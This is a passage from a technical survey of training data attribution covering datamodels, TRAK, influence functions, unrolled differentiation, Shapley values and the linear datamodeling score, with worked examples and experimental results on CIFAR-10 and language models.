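# Datamodels, TRAK and influence functions for training data attribution

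## The question training data attribution answers

Training data attribution assigns each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on one chosen output of the model. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, find mislabeled or poisoned examples, and select training data. To build datamodels, which are one source of scores, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple function to the results. Influence functions give scores using a single trained model and the shape of its loss. TRAK combines ideas from both methods and needs a few trained models. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) traces the field's growth to 2017, when Koh and Liang brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning.

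Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of an airplane. Which training images made it do so, and how would it have labeled the photograph without them? Anyone with the training data and enough computing time can check a proposed answer by deleting the images, retraining and looking at the new label. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. For each of 300 test photographs, the researchers searched for a small set of training images whose removal would make newly trained networks misclassify the photograph on average. Removing about 0.4 percent of the training set was enough for roughly half of the photographs, and removing fewer than 40 images was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed the misclassification in more than 90 percent of cases. The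 set sizes are upper limits, since the search may have missed smaller sets that would have had the same effect.

### The model output as a function of the training set

The training set, S, consists of inputs with their labels. The learning algorithm is the entire procedure that turns S into a trained model, including the network's architecture, its random starting values and the optimizer. The target example, x, is the input whose output needs explaining (many papers call it the query). The model output function, f(x; S), gives the single number that results from training on S and evaluating the trained model on x. The learning algorithm and x stay fixed while S varies.

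Researchers can choose which model output to track. Ilyas and colleagues used the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes for one class before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is positive when the classifier chooses the correct label. They rejected the simplest output, whether the classifier is right or wrong, because it discards the model's confidence and suits least-squares regression badly. For language models, a common choice is the loss on a particular piece of text. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of a loss or other output is the list of its rates of change with respect to each of the model's parameters.

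Two training runs on the same data usually produce different networks, because the starting values and the order of the examples differ. The networks may reach similar accuracy and still disagree about individual photographs. So f(x; S) is a random variable. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) conclude in *TRAK* that the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between random seeds. Most methods therefore try to predict the average output over training runs, E[f(x; S)], and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes this expectation in its definition of what a method has to predict. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of runs. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 networks per training subset in one comparison, and Park and colleagues averaged five.

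A score of this kind describes what the training recipe tends to do with the data, and it may fit any one network poorly. *MAGIC* (2025) departs from the usual practice by aiming to predict how one specific model, rather than a newly initialized one, would have behaved with different training data. Someone investigating a network already in use would probably want that prediction, while someone choosing data for the next run has more use for the average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the whole distribution of outputs over runs. The paper reports training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean, which a method that predicts only averages would miss.

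### Removing one example and removing many

The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the change in the average output when z alone is missing:

E[f(x; S)] − E[f(x; S∖{z})]

If f is the correct-class margin, a positive value means z helped. Measuring this effect directly for every image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 retrainings, and many times that to average out the training noise. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on half of the data in 17 seconds. At that speed, 50,000 runs take about ten days on one processor, and repeating each run 100 times takes nearly three years.

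Cost aside, the leave-one-out effect can be uninformative. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training set holds plenty of similar pictures, taking one away hardly changes the margin, and every one of them gets a score near zero even though together they may matter a great deal. What the original question about the airplane calls for is the effect of removing a group R:

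E[f(x; S) − f(x; S∖R)]

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a test of attribution methods based on this quantity. The experimenters chose 100 test examples that networks from five random seeds all classified correctly. For each one, they removed the highest-scoring training examples in six increasing amounts and retrained three times per amount, for a total of 1,800 retrainings. They then checked whether the average result for each amount was a misclassification.

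Nobody can measure all groups this way, since a set of 50,000 images has 2 to the power of 50,000 subsets. Nearly all methods therefore rely on an additivity assumption, which is that the effect of a group equals the sum of the scores of its members. Write τ(x) for the score vector, with one number for each training example. Write 1_S′ for the membership vector of a subset S′, with a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each example outside it. The prediction for a model trained on S′ is then, up to a constant,

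τ(x) · 1_S′

that is, the sum of the scores of the examples that are present. The predicted effect of removing R is τ(x) · 1_R. If four images have the scores 0.5, 0.2, 0 and −0.1, removing the images that score 0.5 and −0.1 should lower the margin by 0.4. The usual benchmark, the linear datamodeling score, checks how well such sums rank the outputs of retrained models.

Park and colleagues note that additivity is an explicit assumption of datamodels and is implied by influence functions, because these are first-order approximations in the weights of the training examples. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) uses the same property to save computation, with one gradient calculation per group instead of one per example.

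The effect of removing a group of points is not generally the sum of their individual effects, even when those are exactly right. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this in linear regression, where exact leave-one-out effects take little computation. If the data contain several copies of one point, removing a single copy changes the prediction little because the others remain. Removing all of them can change it by more than the sum of the individual effects, and the ratio between the two has no upper limit. Effects can also cancel. In one of the paper's examples, the two points with the largest individual effects, both positive, have a smaller effect together than one of them has alone.

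*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small example in which additive scores cannot capture the effects of removing groups of training data. There are four groups, and the output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4; otherwise it is 0. Removing any single group leaves the output at 1, so all leave-one-out effects are zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 1, as does removing 3 and 4 together, so additive scores that matched these effects would have to sum to 2 over the four groups. But removing 1 and 3 together, or 2 and 4 together, leaves the output at 1, so the same four scores would also have to sum to 0. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses this kind of failure by adding terms for pairs of examples.

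On image classifiers, the sums have done better than these examples might suggest. Ilyas and colleagues removed sets of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, chosen by several different rules, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the true change in the margin and the sum of the removed images' datamodel weights. Those weights differ from leave-one-out effects because they come from networks trained on random halves of the data. Some halves contain few images from a given cluster of similar images, so each image can receive a share of its cluster's effect.

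### Three routes to the scores

One way to get the scores is to train a model on each of many random subsets of the training set, record f for the target example each time, and find the scores whose sums over each subset best match the recorded outputs. The fitted function, which Ilyas and colleagues call a datamodel, is a surrogate for the whole training process. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, though they used the same networks for every target example. The method treats training as a black box, so it needs no theory of how networks learn. But it requires so many models that it is impractical for any model that takes a lot of compute to train even once.

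An influence function is the derivative of a model output with respect to one training example's weight in the loss, so it measures how fast the output would change if that example counted slightly more or less. Researchers can estimate it from a single trained model, without retraining, by combining the gradient of the output with the gradient of the training example's loss and correcting for the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The standard derivation assumes that the loss has a single, well-defined minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks generally meet neither condition, and Deng and colleagues review a good deal of work on adapting the method to them.

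Another approach, unrolling, follows the training run itself. An example changes the parameters at the steps where the algorithm uses it, and every later step starts from the changed parameters. Unrolling tracks that change to the end of training, exactly or approximately. It needs information about the run, such as intermediate versions of the model, but the run need not have settled at a minimum. MAGIC uses this approach. Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect unrolling to curvature by showing that influence functions emerge as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming a convex loss.

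TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, can be classed as either a surrogate method or a variant of influence functions. Park and colleagues replace the trained network with a linear approximation, which turns the problem into logistic regression, and then use a known formula for leave-one-out effects. This makes TRAK a surrogate method, because the scores come from a simplified stand-in for the network. But they also remark that the formula for a single model follows from an influence function if one replaces the true curvature with the Gauss-Newton approximation, a simpler form that is never negative in any direction. Deng and colleagues and *Generalized Group Data Attribution* both class TRAK as a variant of influence functions. Surrogate and curvature methods therefore differ in degree, by how much of the answer comes from actual retraining and how much from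 an approximation around existing models.

### Cause, resemblance and evidence

Someone who asks where an output came from may also want training examples that resemble it, or documents that support it. These questions differ from the causal one, although the answers overlap. The overlap is considerable for images. Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest datamodel weights, both positive and negative, consistently fell on training images that looked like the target.

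Resemblance alone is a weaker guide to which training examples affect a model's output. Park and colleagues tested 100 image-caption pairs on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each pair, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5 percent of the training set, and retrained. The similarity that the model computed between image and caption fell by 0.36 when they removed the examples with the highest TRAK scores, but by only 0.11 when they removed the pair's nearest neighbors, as measured by CLIP's own similarity. One of those neighbors, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score, meaning that by TRAK's estimate it had made the match worse. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that in image generators, visual resemblance and causal attribution diverge as training sets grow, because the generated images depend less and less on any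 particular piece of training data.

With text, the usual confusion is between what caused an output and what supports it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source that supports an output a corroborative attribution, and a training source that strongly influenced it a contributive one. A source can corroborate an output without having been in the training data. Some tools provide neither kind of attribution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, built for the openly documented OLMo language models. It takes a few seconds to find passages in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text that match parts of a response word for word. Its developers warn against treating the matches as causes of the response or as citations for it.

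Researchers have tested the difference with fact tracing, a task from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) in which a method has to find the training texts behind a fact that a language model has stated. One baseline is BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a question and needs no access to the model. BM25 is much better than TRAK at finding texts that state the fact. But when Park and colleagues removed texts and retrained a small language model on the rest, removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores lowered accuracy on the facts by 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for BM25's choices and 12 percent for the texts that the benchmark marks as stating the facts. Errors in the benchmark's labels may account for some of the gap. Park and colleagues also suggest that the model combines facts from several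 texts or picks up a sentence pattern. For example, it could learn from a sentence about Bulgarians to call a person from Korea "Korean". In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that plants false facts in the training data, removing the top ten examples found by attribution methods and retraining also suppressed the false answers more than removing those found by the baselines.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion parameters, which was too expensive to retrain. They took one extra training step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, so they tested the effect of adding data to a finished model, not of removing it. Sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, those retrieved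 by BM25 by 0.41, and those retrieved by TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, by 0.90. Some influential passages supported the answer only indirectly. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, from which the model could have inferred Dutch. As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar retrieved more passages that state the fact. Even in the largest model, however, passages that state the fact moved the prediction less than those TrackStar retrieved.

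## Datamodels built by retraining on random subsets

Fitting a datamodel is an ordinary regression problem. Each input is a vector recording which training examples are in a random subset, and the label is the output of a network trained on that subset. Ilyas and colleagues took the idea from surrogate modeling, a standard way to study processes too complicated to analyze directly.

### The fitting procedure

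For a single target example x, the procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a subset Sᵢ at random from all subsets that contain a fraction α of the training set.
2. Train a network from scratch on Sᵢ.
3. Record the network's correct-class margin on x, which is f(x; Sᵢ).
4. Repeat this m times and fit a linear function from membership vectors to margins, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on networks left out of the fit.

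The fit minimizes

(1/m) Σᵢ (w · 1_Sᵢ + b − f(x; Sᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

over the weights w, one for each training example, and the constant b. The first term is the mean squared error over the m networks. The second is an L1 penalty, meaning a charge proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and λ sets its strength. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The fitted w serves as the score vector τ(x).

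Random subsets vary the presence of all training examples at once, so every trained network provides some information about every weight in the datamodel. The datamodel is linear, though Ilyas and colleagues concede that they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to capture deep network training, apart from the fact that it works. Linearity makes the result easy to use, because the k images whose removal should lower the margin most are those with the k largest weights, whereas a function with interactions between images would require a search to find them.

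Ilyas and colleagues used a statistical test to help them choose the margin as the output. Least squares suits outputs that are normally distributed when the subset is fixed and only the training noise varies. The researchers trained 200 networks on one subset of CIFAR-10 and checked, for every test image, whether the 200 outputs looked normally distributed. Almost every image failed the check when the output was correctness, the probability of the correct class or the cross-entropy loss. For the margin, the results were what one would expect from normal data. Correctness also varies too little, since more than 30 percent of the test images were classified correctly by all the networks or incorrectly by all of them, and a regression has no variation to explain for those images. The researchers describe the test as a heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit.

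The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, in line with the expectation that most training images don't affect a given target. It also prevents the regression from fitting noise. A datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks without the penalty made less accurate predictions for new subsets than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty. The researchers tried 100 values of λ for each target, kept the one that gave the best predictions on 50,000 held-out networks, and then refitted the datamodel on all the networks.

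The training of the networks does not depend on the target, so the same pool of networks can be used for every target. After training each network, the researchers recorded its margins on all 60,000 training and test images of CIFAR-10 and could then discard the network. They needed only two tables, one listing the images each network was trained on and the other listing its margins. Each additional target requires another regression but no more network training. The drawback is that errors in the weights are correlated across targets, since a network that happens to do well on one image of a dog will tend to do well on others.

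When the target is itself a training example, its datamodel uses only the networks whose subsets left it out. Otherwise the regression would mix the effect of the other images with the potentially large effect of training on the target's own label. At α = 0.5, this leaves about half of the networks for each training image.

Training the pool of networks is the most compute-intensive step. At 17 seconds per network, 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks take 59 days on one processor, or about a week on a machine with eight. The researchers also trained 150,000 networks at α = 0.5 on Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite photographs labeled by land use. They used 21,404 training images from it, in 62 classes. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) examines how well proxy models that need less compute can substitute for models too large to retrain so often.

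### What subsets of equal size can identify

A small example shows what the regression can and cannot recover. Four training examples, A, B, C and D, have true weights 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the output is exactly the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset. With α = 0.5, each subset contains two examples, so there are six possible subsets.

| Subset | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B | 3 |
| A, C | 2 |
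| A, D | 1 |
| B, C | 1 |
| B, D | 0 |
| C, D | −1 |

A natural estimate of an example's weight is the mean output over subsets that contain it minus the mean output over subsets that don't. For A this is 2 − 0 = 2, for B it is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, for C it is 2/3 − 4/3 = −2/3, and for D it is 0 − 2 = −2. So C looks harmful although it has no effect. A pair without C contains one more of the other examples than a pair with C does, and those examples have an average weight of 2/3, so the estimate for C is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. When all subsets have the same size, the difference in means compares an example's weight with the average weight of the others.

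Linear regression meets the same limit. The weights 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 with a constant of 1 reproduce all six outputs perfectly, just as the true weights do with a constant of 0. Adding any number c to every weight and subtracting 2c from the constant changes no prediction for a pair. The data therefore determine how much better A is than B, but they cannot show where zero lies. (The differences in means are these centered weights times 4/3. The factor is n/(n − 1) for n training examples, which is practically 1 for 50,000.)

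The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between training sets of equal size. It does affect predictions about removing examples, because adding c to every weight adds c times the number of removed examples to the predicted effect. Among fits that predict equally well, the L1 penalty favors the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and this sum is smallest when the median weight is zero. If most of 50,000 images are irrelevant to a target, the penalty therefore gives the irrelevant images the correct weight of zero. With only four examples, the penalty does not resolve the ambiguity, because both sets of weights above have absolute values that sum to 4. Including each example independently with some probability would avoid the problem, because the subsets would then differ in size.

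### Duplicates and the choice of α

Suppose the output is 1 if the training set contains at least one of two duplicate images and 0 if it contains neither. Removing either image from the full training set doesn't change the output, so both leave-one-out effects are 0, but removing both images lowers the output by 1.

Including each image in a random subset independently with probability p is nearly the same as drawing a fraction α = p of a large training set. One duplicate changes the output only when the other is absent, which happens with probability 1 − p. The best linear fit therefore gives each duplicate a weight of 1 − p, with a constant of p².

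| p | Weight of each duplicate | Predicted effect of removing both | True effect | Share of output variance that the fit misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 82% |

At p = 0.5, the two weights add up to the true effect of removing both duplicates, but the fit predicts outputs of 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, when the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. No choice of weights can capture that the second copy adds nothing once the first is there. At p = 0.9, the subsets almost always contain at least one copy, so the fit assigns little weight to either. At p = 0.1, they rarely contain both, so each copy gets nearly the full weight and the sum overstates the effect of removing both.

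The right fraction p depends on the size of the group. With ten interchangeable images, each gets the weight (1 − p)⁹, which is about 0.13 at p = 0.2 but only about 0.002 at p = 0.5, too small for a regression on noisy margins to detect. Small subsets therefore reveal the effects of large groups. When a target depends on two or three particular images, large subsets work better, because small ones usually omit all of them and the regression can't easily identify which of the many absent images mattered.

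Ilyas and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated data, using linear regression as the learning algorithm. The data points had 150 yes-or-no features, each present in 10 to 50 percent of them. The team fitted datamodels at many values of α and used them to predict the effect of removing every training point with a given feature. Datamodels with high α predicted best for rare features, and those with low α for common ones. On CIFAR-10, the α = 0.1 datamodel for one target gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the α = 0.5 datamodel did not pick out, while for other targets the reverse happened.

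Networks trained on small subsets are also less accurate, so the datamodel's weights describe a weaker classifier than the one people would use. The table gives the number of networks trained at each fraction and their accuracy on test images.

| α | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Satellite-image networks | Satellite-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | none |
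| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

Networks trained on the full data reached 93.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8 percent on satellite images. No single subset fraction α was best for every purpose. The researchers used α = 0.5 to predict the effects of removing training images from CIFAR-10, 0.75 for the same task on the satellite images, and 0.2 to cluster similar CIFAR-10 images.

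### How well the predictions hold up

The most direct way to check datamodels is to test their predictions on new random subsets of the same size. Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each new subset of CIFAR-10 and averaged their margins. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions exceeded 0.99.

That figure pools all the test images, and some images have high margins whichever subset is used for training. A predictor that used only each image's average margin would therefore also achieve part of the correlation. Plots for three randomly chosen images show that the linear relation holds for single targets too. A harder measure is the rank correlation across subsets for one target at a time, which is also the basis of the linear datamodeling score. Averaged over the test images, it was 0.32 for datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks, and it is lower when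 fewer networks are used. This measurement appears to compare predictions with the results of single networks, whose training noise no function of the training set can predict, so even perfect weights would have fallen well short of 1. The two numbers are compatible because datamodels predict the average outcome of training very well, while the outcome of one run depends heavily on chance.

The datamodels were fitted to random halves of the training set, so removing chosen images from the full set tests them under different conditions. The correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual effects on CIFAR-10 came from such removals, with 20 networks retrained for each, and the correlation for satellite images was 0.90. The researchers then looked for removals that would make the predictions fail. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the actual effects scattered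 more widely around the predictions, but the correlation stayed high. Removing as many as 2,560 images with zero weight hardly changed the margin, as predicted. The weights also predicted effects on a different network architecture, ResNet-18, though less accurately.

Ilyas and colleagues also used these predictions to search for small sets of images whose removal flips a classification. For each of the 300 targets, they removed the training images with the largest weights, in eight amounts from 10 to 1,280, and retrained 20 networks each time. They then interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. Removing exactly that number produced a negative average margin for only 67 percent of the targets, so they removed 20 percent more images, which raised the share to 92 percent. The figure of about 0.4 percent of the training set for half of the photographs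 includes these extra images.

Flipping a fifth of the predictions took 40 removals per target with datamodels and more than 600 with the best alternative way of choosing images to remove. The alternatives were distance in a network's internal representation, TracIn (which compares gradients at several points during training), influence functions, and random images of the same class. The researchers computed influence functions only for the last layer of a network, so the comparison is weak evidence about influence functions in general.

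Relabeling takes even fewer images than removal. For each target, the researchers took the wrong class that networks rated highest and gave that label to the training images with the largest weights. For half of the targets, relabeling 35 images was enough to flip the prediction, compared with about 200 removals. Removal shows that a prediction needs certain images, but relabeling also adds evidence for the wrong class, so it can work even when a prediction has broad support.

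Large weights also revealed test images that closely resembled training images. This overlap, called train-test leakage, inflates a classifier's test accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers CIFAR-10 test images alongside the training images with the largest weights, and asked whether any showed the same object or scene. Nine people judged each case. For roughly 10 percent of the test set, more than half of them saw a match in at least one training image.

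The satellite photographs come with geographic coordinates, so the researchers could check for leaked images without human judgment. They counted a test image as leaked if it lay within a certain distance of a training image, and as detected if that training image had one of the ten largest weights. Datamodels found more leaked images than nearest neighbors in a network's representation did. About 20 percent of the test images lay within a quarter of a mile of a training image, even though the dataset's makers had already removed duplicates.

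### Empirical influence and Shapley values

Two years before datamodels, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had trained thousands of networks on random subsets for a different purpose. They wanted to test a theory that networks have to memorize rare training examples in order to classify similar rare examples correctly later. For that they needed the effect of each training example on each test example. Their estimate of the influence of z on x is

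P(correct on x | z in the subset) − P(correct on x | z not in the subset)

where the probabilities run over random subsets and training noise. Ilyas and colleagues call this quantity empirical influence. It needs neither gradients nor a regression. When x and z are the same example, it measures memorization, meaning how much more often a network gets an example right after training on it.

Leave-one-out retraining takes on the order of n/σ² training runs to estimate the effects of all n training examples with a standard deviation of σ. Random subsets reduce this to the order of 1/σ², regardless of n, because each network contributes to the estimate for every example. Larger subsets come closer to the leave-one-out effect but leave fewer networks that have not seen a given example. Feldman and Zhang used subsets with 70 percent of the data. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class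 version of the image collection, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection. By their error bound, the typical error of a single influence estimate is at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the accuracy on a test image of the same class by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those had only one such training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike. A high subset fraction should help in these cases. A procedure that needed less computation, retraining only the last layer of the network on each subset, failed completely at detecting memorized examples and gave much worse influence estimates.

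Ilyas and colleagues proved that, when each network is trained on a random half of the data and the number of networks is unlimited, empirical influence equals the weights of an unpenalized least-squares datamodel for correctness, up to a constant factor. The differences in means for A, B, C and D above illustrate this. With a limited number of networks, however, the two approaches predict very differently. Predictions from empirical influence, computed from 100,000 CIFAR-10 networks, had an average rank correlation of 0.053 with the outputs of networks trained on new subsets. Replacing correctness with the margin raised this to 0.213, and replacing the difference in means with the lasso raised it to the 0.32 reported above. The change of output therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the regression does. Feldman and Zhang, however, were not trying to predict outputs and needed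 only to find the few largest influences.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar procedure in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They define the average marginal effect of an example as the expected change in the model's behavior when that example is added to a random training subset, and they estimate the effects of all examples jointly with the lasso. If only k of N examples have large effects, their estimator needs on the order of k log N training runs. This slow growth with N is the theoretical argument for sparse regression. Sparse regression would not help if the behavior depended weakly on a great many examples.

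Lin and colleagues also show that for one way of sampling subsets, the average marginal effect is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are training examples and the payoff is the model output. An example's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added to the training set, averaged over all orders in which the examples can be added. The values of all examples sum to the difference between the output with the full training set and the output with none.

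An example is equally likely to appear at any position in a random order, so the Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as empirical influence averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1. For each of the two duplicates, the Shapley value is the average of 1 − p over that range, which is 1/2. For each of ten interchangeable images, it is 1/10. In both cases the values sum to the correct total of 1.

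Averaging an example's influence over all subsets equally gives its Banzhaf value. Feldman and Zhang remark that their influence for subsets of half the data is closely related to a different index, the Shapley value, because most subsets of a large training set contain about half of it. The two indices agree for a pair of duplicates but diverge for larger groups. Each of ten interchangeable images has a Shapley value of 0.1, while at α = 0.5 its weight is about 0.002. Averaging over α guarantees a fair total, but the result no longer predicts what happens at any particular training set size.

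### When a linear function is enough

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, explain what a linear datamodel captures and omits, without assuming anything about how networks learn. They use harmonic analysis, which breaks a complicated function into simple components that do not overlap. Here, the function takes a list of which training examples are present and returns the model output, averaged over training noise.

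Let each example enter the training set independently with probability p, and let xᵢ be 1 if example i is present and 0 if it is absent. Define

φᵢ = (xᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

which has mean 0 and variance 1. For a group G of examples, let φ_G be the product of the φᵢ of its members, and for the empty group let it be 1. Every possible output function can then be written in exactly one way as

f = Σ_G c_G φ_G

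The numbers c_G are called Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of the empty group is the average output. The coefficients of single examples describe additive effects, and those of larger groups describe interactions. Because the components are uncorrelated, the mean of f² is the sum of the squared coefficients. This sum splits into B₀ from the empty group, B₁ from single examples and B₂₊ from groups of two or more.

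The best linear datamodel keeps the constant and the single-example components and drops the rest. The weight of example i is cᵢ / √(p(1 − p)), which equals the average change in the output when i joins a random subset. This result holds for every p, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had proved it only for random halves. The mean squared error of the fit is B₂₊. An L1 penalty sets the coefficients below a threshold to zero and shrinks the others by the same amount, so even the large weights end up somewhat too small.

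For the two duplicates, the coefficient of the pair is −p(1 − p), so the error is p²(1 − p)², or 1/16 at p = 0.5. Training more networks cannot reduce this error, because it comes from using a linear model.

Why should interactions be small in real training? Saunshi and colleagues answer with a property called noise stability. Take a random training set, then go through the examples one by one, keeping each example's status with probability ρ and drawing it afresh otherwise. The noise stability h(ρ) is the average product of the outputs for the original set and the altered one. In terms of the coefficients,

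h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

where each Bₖ is the sum of squared coefficients for groups of k examples. Altering the training set weakens the contribution of large groups most, since a group's component survives only if all of its members keep their status. If the outputs for overlapping training sets are nearly the same, there cannot be much weight on large groups. Precisely,

B₂₊ / h(1) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1)) / (1 − ρ²)

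Models trained on two large training sets from the same source should behave similarly on a test image, which makes the left side small.

The same formula can be used to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting it. The researcher trains networks on pairs of related subsets for a few values of ρ, averages the products of their outputs, and fits a low-degree polynomial with no negative coefficients to the averages. The polynomial gives estimates of B₀ and B₁, and subtracting these from h(1), the mean squared output, leaves B₂₊, the datamodel's error. The number of training runs needed for an estimation error of ε is on the order of 1/ε³, regardless of the number of training examples. A regression could need on the order of N/ε² runs, or fewer if the weights are sparse.

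Saunshi and colleagues tried the method on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with p = 0.5 and trained 12,000 networks for each of three values of ρ. They trained so many partly because they used ten random seeds for each training set. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated error was below 10 percent of the mean squared output. The estimates were still somewhat noisy, since those from two choices of ρ had a rank correlation of about 0.8.

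The 10 percent figure is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because it is relative to the mean squared output, which includes the square of the average output. The relative error can be small simply because the output hardly varies. In the duplicates example at p = 0.5, the error of 1/16 is only 8 percent of the mean squared output of 3/4, yet the linear fit misses a third of the variance. The same caution applies to the finding that the fit is best for images that networks classify confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worst for those near the decision boundary. A margin far from zero has a large average square, which lowers the relative error even if the interactions are just as strong.

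Adding up individual effects can also fail to predict the effect of removing a group. The average effect of removing a group from a random subset is p times the sum of the group's weights, since each member is present with probability p, plus a correction for interactions within the group. Saunshi and colleagues' best general bound on this correction grows exponentially with the size of the group, and they construct a case where it does grow that fast. Suppose that a network classifies a photograph correctly exactly when the training set contains more than half of a certain collection of related images. If p is above one half, a random subset nearly always exceeds this threshold by a wide margin. Removing one image then has almost no effect, but removing many changes the outcome, so the sum of the individual effects underestimates the group's effect by an exponential factor.

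In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, effects grew in proportion to the number of removed images or more slowly. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the margin may be part of the reason. If the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve as related images accumulate, it levels off near 1, where further images seem to add nothing, but the logarithm of the odds keeps rising. For the logistic function, this logarithm is exactly linear in the number of related images, so individual effects add up. The margin used by Ilyas and colleagues is similar, but it compares the correct class with the strongest wrong class instead of all wrong classes together. An additive effect on the margin can therefore look like a threshold in the probability. This argument does not establish that networks follow such a curve, although it is consistent with the improvement from 0.053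 to 0.213 when the margin replaced correctness.

Each of these results holds for a single value of p. An arbitrary function could behave quite differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, so the results don't guarantee that weights fitted to random halves of the training set will predict the effect of removing examples from the full set. Saunshi and colleagues think a trained network probably changes little when its training set grows by 20 percent, but they leave proving this to future work.

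## Testing whether scores predict retraining

To test attribution scores, researchers retrain models on new subsets of the training data and compare the models' outputs with the scores' predictions. Park and colleagues turned this comparison into a benchmark, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), because they saw problems with the existing tests. Judging the highest-scoring examples by eye is subjective. Comparing scores with measured leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation for large models. Results on a side task, such as finding mislabeled data, may depend on the details of the task.

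### The linear datamodeling score

For a target example x, draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M, each containing a fraction α of the training set. The LDS of the score vector τ(x) is

LDS(τ, x) = ρ( {E[f(x; Sⱼ)]}, {τ(x) · 1_Sⱼ} ), with j running from 1 to M

The first list contains the average output of the models trained on each subset. The second contains the predicted output for each subset, which is the sum of its examples' scores. ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation after replacing each number with its rank in its list. It is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

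Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each, 500 in all. For each of 2,000 target examples, they averaged the output over the five models and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the attribution method's predictions across the 100 subsets. The reported LDS is the mean of these correlations over the targets, with a confidence interval from resampling the subsets. The same 500 models are used for every target and every attribution method, so testing another method requires no more retraining. The software library *dattri* (2024) uses the same definition, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) relies mainly on the LDS for its comparisons.

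The LDS depends on the model and the output as well as the attribution method. Park and colleagues tracked the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. They point out that every method's LDS is limited if the output is not close to a linear function of which training examples are present. They also removed a final nonlinear layer from BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question (the QNLI task). That layer makes the outputs level off and lowers the LDS. Bae, Lin and colleagues kept the layer in similar tests for *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*.

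### What the score ignores
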